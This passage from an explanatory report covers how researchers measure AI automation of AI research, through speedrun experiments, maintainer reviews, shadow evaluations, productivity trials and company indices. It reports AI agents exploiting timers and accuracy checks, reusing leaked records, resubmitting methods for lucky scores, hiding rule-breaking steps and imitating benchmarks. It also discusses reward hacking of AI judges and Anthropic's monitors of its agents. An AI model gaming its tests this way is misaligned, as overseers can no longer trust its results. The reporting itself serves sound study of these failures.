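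The maintainer of the speedrun thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but these gave only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only the acceptable ideas would cut the two horizons to roughly $2,000 and $1,150. He particularly liked a change by GPT-5.5 to the way the program loads its data, but called most of the work "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, most of them small variations on a few settings. The agents also tried tricks that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required accuracy.

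METR also had to stop the agents from cheating in cruder ways. It moved the timer and the accuracy check into files the agents couldn't edit, after they had tried to exploit earlier versions. In METR's first runs, which started from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 reused later improvements from its training data. METR discarded those results and chose a starting point recent enough that none of the models showed any knowledge of later records.

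### How firm the dollar figures are

The horizons depend heavily on the human price, as METR's own recalculation shows:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the price of human labor tenfold makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times longer, and at the lowest price the ranking of the two models reverses. The $14,400 is also above Opus 4.8's spending limit, so using that figure assumes that the agent would have found nothing more if it had continued.

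The true human price is probably above $2,500. One contributor told METR that he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, and METR did not count those hours. Spread over his 18 records, they come to 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six improvements. Including them would roughly double the human price and lengthen the agents' horizons. However, METR had to rely on people's memories and on an AI judge that can be badly wrong. For one record, the judge estimated 7 hours and the contributor 40.

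METR also counted computing costs for the agents but not for the human contributors. Each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all his records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents had 32 chips running continuously, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. METR thinks a more frugal set-up would not change the horizons much, because the agents' progress was slowing anyway. This argument is more convincing for the weaker models than for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which were still finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars.

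An essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gives a very different figure. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. Both results can be right, because an agent stops spending once it completes a time-horizon task, whereas the speedrun has no set end point and each improvement leaves fewer that agents can find.

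METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had little effect on progress in the speedrun. An earlier note by METR (2026) found four records that the official history credits partly to AI agents. One agent discovered that the program was silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. All four improvements were real but fairly shallow, as were many recent human ones. Each also had a human co-author, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed first or what they cost.

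These results are also dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends. The horizon rose from zero to thousands of dollars between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8, so it could be much higher for current models.

### What the tests leave out

Each of these tests tells the agent what problem to solve. Kaggle contests come with clean data and a measure of success, which MLE-bench notes researchers often have to work out for themselves. A PaperBench agent also knows that the method works, because it has been published. The speedrun contributors did not know which ideas would work, and they spent most of their time on ones that failed. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 hours exploring before he had a hypothesis, and only 3 to 5 hours tuning it.

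The tests also make experiments artificially cheap. Checking a speedrun idea takes minutes, so an agent can try 650 versions. Some changes to the way companies train their largest models can only be judged after millions of dollars of computing. Running 650 trials at $1 million each would cost $650 million, so a company needs researchers who can guess which few are worth running. None of these tests measures that skill well. The agents in MLE-bench showed little sign of it in 2024. They rarely considered how long their programs would take, and GPT-4o apparently never tried to use a second chip when given one.

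METR expects some work at the leading companies, such as improving a model after its main training, to take few resources to check, and these tests are a better guide to that work. But the speedrun's model has only 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), while the largest models have more than 100 billion.

These tests also don't include long projects. The longest run in any of them lasted five days, and the longest human attempts at PaperBench took 48 hours of work. Research projects at AI companies can take months, and people get better at the work as they go. One speedrun contributor built his own platform for running experiments, and another drew some of his ideas from a year of thinking and talking with other contributors.

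Evaluators have begun to fill some of these gaps. MirrorCode, a test by METR and Epoch AI, asks agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. METR reports that agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. The benchmark tests whether agents can do long tasks, but not whether they can choose a question, since the finished program shows them exactly what to build. *ARE-bench* (2026) instead takes its tasks from real researchers' sessions and workspaces, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses open scientific problems, which have no finished answer to copy.

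## Tests of open-ended research and judgement

Programs scored nearly all the work in the tests described so far. That limits those tests to verifiable tasks, where software can check success against a clear standard. AI research also includes judgement tasks, which give little or slow feedback and need an expert to assess the result. For example, a researcher has to choose a question and decide whether a failed experiment means the idea is wrong. Evaluators ask people to judge how well agents do this kind of work.

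### Code that passes its tests

A software project's tests check only part of what the project needs. METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all of the developers' hidden tests for a task in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

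METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged whether the projects could accept them without substantial extra work. None qualified, including four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong. The staff estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix these four, about a third of the 1.3 hours.

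The sample was tiny, the scaffold was basic, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. For a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic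 tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The true gap could be smaller than 24 points if some maintainers recognised the human changes, which were already part of their projects.

Some rejections were about style, while others were for code that did not fix the problem or broke something else. METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change after a first rejection.

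METR also found that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' acceptance, by about 10 points a year. That would worry anyone who forecasts from benchmarks, but the evidence is weak. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. METR's maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem. OpenAI has since had five experienced engineers check each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark.

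### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on much broader problems than the well-defined fixes that maintainers review, using a design they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from a research paper that was not yet public, so it could not look up the answer. Researchers who had spent months on the same question for the original paper then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

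The study covered two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data reaching a model for tables has changed in character. For each paper's research question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional money for computing, and full web access.

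The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented servers that kept crashing, and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted the agents would hit errors they couldn't resolve.

The graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and found some minor results interesting. The agents' first ideas resembled the graders' own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. One tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no working signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach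 after five.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they had recognised that their papers were not good enough. They could have a copy of the model review each draft, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The reviewer found many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

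Two case studies can show how agents fail, but not how often. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation here, because the scores were so low and the same mistakes appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. But both questions may have been unusually hard for agents.

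The graders were not neutral either. They had co-authored the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, argue that AI is a normal technology, and the study's results suit that view. The team published the reviews, and the full logs for one of the two papers, so other experts can check the verdict.

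The standard was also high. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI companies don't need every result to be publishable, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up greatly even if they never wrote a good paper.

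### Ten well-scored problems

The most favourable evidence for agents comes from research of that kind. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults of language models to reduce, such as deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in data. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic, and their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Kirgis and colleagues used.

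For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a way to train a small model, ran the training for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. It then tried again, and could see what the other agents had tried. The score came from three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

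A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not do well by improving on only one. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in almost all the simulated conversations that tested for the faults.

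For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and Chen and colleagues implemented them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison strongly favours the agents because each human idea got one attempt, with no chance to revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour rather than a direct contest, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining them.

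Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. They suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems. Another explanation is that the starting point matters little when an agent can fail dozens of times and keep trying.

Having a target score also gave the agents an opportunity to cheat. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, while others hid a step that broke the rules or built training data that imitated the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents had no such score, found no significant reward hacking.

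### What the score does for the agent

A clear score may explain much of the difference between the two studies, because it lets an agent succeed without good judgement. Suppose only one in 50 of an agent's ideas works. Even if the agent has no sense of which ideas are promising, it will find at least one that works about 95% of the time if it can test 150 and keep the best, but only 2% of the time if it has to commit to one.

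The agents in the NeurIPS experiments could run many tests, but they had to interpret the results themselves. When an idea failed on a small dataset, they had to decide whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak. They often decided wrongly, and they had no score that would have revealed the mistake.

The studies differ in other ways too. Chen's agents only had to improve on an untreated model and could adapt published methods, while Kirgis's agents had to produce something original enough for a top conference. Chen also used teams of agents that shared results, and set ten problems instead of Kirgis's two. A cleaner test would give the same agents the same faults without showing them any scores, then have experts judge the methods they chose.

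People had also done some of the hardest thinking before Chen's agents started, by deciding which faults mattered, choosing benchmarks that measured them and checking that the benchmarks worked. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests, so the result depended on how well people had defined the target.

This matters for safety because much alignment research has no good target. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Developers would then be wrongly confident that a new model was safe. The flaws in the two NeurIPS papers were easy for a specialist to see, but a more capable agent might make the same mistakes in a much more convincing paper.

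### METR's judgement tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026 included direct tests of models' judgement, alongside the checkable tasks on which METR found continued exponential progress. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a realistic AI research task, since a good evaluation has to measure something important, run reliably and resist cheating. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

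But the designs had improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is compatible with the verdict on usefulness if a design can be competent without being one that a busy researcher would choose to run. A pass-or-fail question about usefulness would have missed this improvement.

In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy is a good subject because no program can check an argument, so the model has to recognise good reasoning. An agent that can't do this will also struggle to choose between its own research ideas.

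Newsroom America's account is second-hand and gives no sample sizes or scores, so the size of either gap is unclear. The evaluation designs also depend on the tastes of METR's own researchers, who may prefer designs like their own. For the philosophy result, it is also unclear whose scores count as correct, because philosophers often disagree about how good an argument is.

### Why verifiable skills improve first

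The main reason is probably the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This works best when scoring is cheap, fast and accurate. A program can run a set of software tests in seconds. But if an expert spent an hour scoring each of 100,000 attempts, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, the scoring alone would cost $15 million.

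Slow feedback also makes research judgement hard to train. A choice of research direction may take months to show results, and by then the researcher has made hundreds of other decisions that could explain them, so it is unclear which decisions to reward.

Progress so far fits this explanation. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) described large gains from this kind of training, particularly on problems with easily verified answers. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

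How easily software can check a task doesn't fully explain how well agents do it, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run trained models. Software can test much of that code, so some verifiable work is still hard for agents.

Developers could use AI judges to make up for the shortage of expert graders. METR argued in its 2025 update that good judges would make the gap between checkable and uncheckable work less of a barrier. The AI reviews in the NeurIPS study are mildly encouraging, since the agents' own reviewer rated both papers poor, as the human graders did. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on these two papers, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. A model trained to satisfy a weak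 judge could learn to write papers that merely look good, a form of reward hacking that would be hard to catch.

### What a closing gap would look like

One sign of risk would be an AI reviewer that could tell strong unpublished papers from weak ones as reliably as specialists do. Developers could use it to train models on research quality, much as they now train them on code. It might appear before agents' own papers improve, so it could serve as an early warning.

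Another would be agents showing better judgement in a new round of shadow evaluations, by spending more of their budget on promising ideas, repeating a weak experiment before abandoning an idea, and starting again when reviewers reject the basic approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Acceptances for a few dozen papers would be much stronger evidence than one success, which a company could get by submitting many papers to a conference and reporting only the one that got in.

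For evaluation design, the clearest sign would be METR using an AI-designed evaluation in its own work, because its staff would be risking their time on it. In software, the clearest sign would be maintainers accepting AI-written changes as often as human-written ones, with no more revision.

Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Expert standards can change over time, and METR notes that maintainers may change what they accept as agents write and review more code. To separate improvements in models from changes in standards, the same experts could grade old and new work together without knowing which model produced it.

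## Trials of how much AI speeds up developers

The tests described so far measure what an agent can do on its own. A developer who works with an agent has to describe the task, wait for the result, check it and often repair it, so even a capable agent can slow them down.

To measure how much AI speeds up developers, researchers need to know how long the same work would have taken without it. Comparing tasks done with and without AI doesn't show this, because people use AI where they expect it to help. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't has a similar problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found that one company's early adopters of AI tools had been submitting far more work than their colleagues even before they adopted the tools. A randomized trial assigns at random which tasks people may use AI for, so a large difference in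 time is probably due to the AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

Earlier randomized trials found that AI made developers 21% to 56% faster, but on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a METR trial that used real work. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

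Each developer listed bug fixes and features that the project needed, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting work into smaller pieces or adding easy tasks.

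The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' own forecasts suggested that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and METR's 19% estimate adjusts for this.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecasts implied 76 minutes with it. After the trial, they believed AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but it had taken about 119. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting just over 60. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI.

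### Why they were slower

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing on screen.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They already knew the code very well, so AI had less to add. The projects were large and complicated, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. These explanations are plausible but tentative, because a trial with 16 people is too small to compare subgroups reliably.

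Inexperience with the tools could also explain the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. That may be too short a period to rule out inexperience, because He and colleagues later found that developers' gains were still growing after nine months.

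It is also unclear why the developers felt faster. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem quicker. The trial does not show that AI slows down developers in general. Becker and colleagues thought that people starting small projects or working in unfamiliar code might gain a lot from AI.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so it is possible that AI had no effect on either group's speed.

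METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because the developers who expected the most from AI didn't take part. Some refused to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Leaving out one such task can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, but if the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

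METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. In its progress report, METR states more confidently that recent models cause "material acceleration". The Indian Express reported a speedup of about 20%, close to the returning developers' result, which has all of these problems.

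These trials become harder to run as AI improves, because participants lose more by working without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all their tasks or none, which would reduce the incentive to hold back tasks but probably drive away more developers.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

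In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher tried a method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Seven METR staff supplied 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work. The researcher divided that estimate by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. Anthropic had used a similar ratio to analyse 100,000 conversations with Claude.

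The savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. The person with the highest figure had an average of at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. A trial that times one task at a time may therefore miss some of the gain.

The researcher called these figures a "soft upper bound" on the real gain. The judge's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but METR had only 34 human estimates to compare, and the judge's were mostly longer. When several staff estimated their own savings for a few days, every answer was below the transcript estimate.

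People also choose different work once AI makes it quicker. One staff member's sample had eight pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before accepting, and about half of that work would not have happened without AI. Epoch AI has applied a version of the method to pull requests for OpenAI's Codex and warns that it overestimates the gain for this reason.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks, which people would do on a typical day before AI, from uplift on new tasks, which they do once they have AI. METR expects the gain in the value of people's work to fall between the two.

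Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four in meetings, both before and after getting an agent that makes coding four times faster. The old day's work now takes five hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.6 times, which is also what the partial-automation formula gives. The new day's work includes coding that would once have taken 16 hours, so the whole day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, a speedup of 2.5 times. The researcher's output is probably worth between 1.6 and 2.5 times as much as before, although they could truthfully say that AI makes them four times faster at coding.

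The gap between the time AI appears to save and the value it adds is widest for what *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. An interactive dashboard that a researcher would never have built by hand might appear to save days of work but add almost nothing to the project.

### A company that doubled its output

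Field studies avoid the problem of asking people to give up AI, but they lack random assignment. A study by He and colleagues used records from January 2024 to April 2026 for 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. Active developers submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

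Some of that rise would have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate was that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. But when they estimated a single average effect of adoption, the results ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the lowest estimates were not statistically significant. Productive people may also use AI more because they have more to do, which would exaggerate the effect of continued use.

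Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median size grew from 35 changed lines to 61. This is good evidence that they didn't split their work, but weaker evidence that they did more useful work, because AI tends to write longer code. The gain was 44% in projects created since 2022, but in older ones it was only 12% and not statistically significant. That fits METR's 2025 result, which came from old and complex projects. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

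Human review did not keep up, as the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI bots reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, but that figure would not reveal problems that take a long time to appear. If AI companies handle automated research in the same way, people will have fewer chances to notice mistakes or sabotage.

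### From code to finished software

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and measured output about five to seven months after adoption.

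They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. This is their estimate of the combined effect of all three at each stage of the work:

| Stage | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
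| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because the researchers couldn't isolate their contribution. Without those agents, commits still rise to about 2.5 times the baseline, so most of the gap between growth in commits and growth in releases remains. Developers may also put more into each release, which wouldn't show up in a count of releases.

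The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it at 0.25. At an elasticity of 0, neither can replace any of the other, and at 1 the fixed-weight formula from the discussion of labour and computing power applies. If both inputs had equal weight, tripling the amount of code would raise output by 24% at an elasticity of 0.25, compared with 73% at an elasticity of 1. At 0.25, even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. AI research may have different bottlenecks, so these numbers don't carry over directly.

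App stores show a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared across four marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need more time to find them.

The two field studies offer different explanations for why gains grow over time. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, but couldn't separate the effect of use from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains levelled off for months and then jumped after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models mattered more than practice. If so, uplift could rise quickly with each new model, without people having to learn new habits first.

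### Reading staff reports of productivity

When people at AI companies say how much AI speeds them up, they may be reporting how much faster they finish tasks rather than how much more valuable their work becomes, which is what matters for AI progress. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answers were that AI made their tasks 3 times faster but their work only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable.

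Even the value figures could be too high. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. If the same error applied to people who report being 3 times faster, which means tasks take 67% less time, the true saving would be 27%, or a speedup of about 1.4 times. This is only an illustration, because METR knows of no other study that has compared developers' beliefs with their measured times, and the error could be larger or smaller with newer tools.

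METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may not be typical.

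Counts of code, by contrast, are accurate but are a poor measure of its value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge each day implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled its researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, but lines of code on GitHub have grown far more than releases, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

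METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers as well as the people using the tools. It also wants to survey its 2026 respondents again. They expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, and METR could compare that forecast with what they report then.

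## What AI companies report about automation of their own research

AI companies have information that outside researchers cannot collect, such as their agents' logs, their code and records of how their staff spend the day. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published figures based on this information. Each company decides what to count and what to release. In January 2026 CSET said that evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

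### The share of code that AI writes

Google was one of the first companies to report the share of its code written by AI. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

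These percentages depend on what counts as AI-written. One engineer might accept a suggested ending for a half-typed line, while another asks an agent for a whole program. Both add to the AI share, but the second engineer has handed over much more of the work.

A high share also does not mean that people write less code. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they used to. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the engineers would still be writing 1.6 times as much as before, and they would be writing less only if Claude's share were above 87.5%. The extra code also needs checking, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

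### Epoch AI's task list

Writing code is only part of AI research. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a list of all the tasks involved, so that people could track which ones AI had taken over. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. The occupation in it closest to AI research has tasks such as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

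Epoch's list has more than sixty narrower tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Its staff split a task whenever they thought AI might automate its parts at very different times. They divided tasks that need research taste especially finely, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

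| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Looks things up or polishes text now and then | Work much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the parts |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a broad request | Supervise, correct and approve |
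| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch's researchers call the ratings quite subjective. They also warn that a list of what people do now could be irrelevant if future AI systems do research in a completely different way. Such systems might never need to write a memo summarising their findings, for example.

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch's scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records to work out how much of its AI research and development was at each level. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work was at level 5.

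People therefore still have a real role when Claude "leads". In one case Anthropic described, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. At level 5, Claude would have deployed the fix itself.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the index partly relies on ratings by Claude and weights tasks by human working time. Both choices could distort the result. For example, if an engineer spends an afternoon guiding Claude and then writes "Claude fixed the data loader" on Slack, a Claude model reading that message might overrate Claude's share of the work because the message doesn't mention the engineer's guidance. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. People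 could check for this by rating a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

Weighting by time could raise or lower the figure, depending on which hours Anthropic uses. Suppose a team works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them on a task. Claude then takes over the task, and the team spends one hour a week supervising Claude. Claude leads 25% of the team's work if tasks are weighted by the hours the team spent on them before the change, but about 3% (one hour in 31) if they are weighted by the hours the team spends now.

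The index is also sensitive to where raters draw the line between levels 3 and 4. About two-thirds of Anthropic's work was at level 3 in August, so a slightly better model or a slightly more generous rater could move much of it to level 4. This may explain some of the rise from 1% to 26%.

In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. I think that goes too far, because the index measures who does the work and not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took people no time, the partial-automation formula would give a speedup of 1.35 times from that work alone. Supervision would reduce that speedup, and Claude's help with the level 3 work would add to it by an amount the index does not show.

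Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One monitor checks every action before it is carried out, and that month it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. The second monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people look at roughly one in every one to two million.

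### OpenAI's research intern

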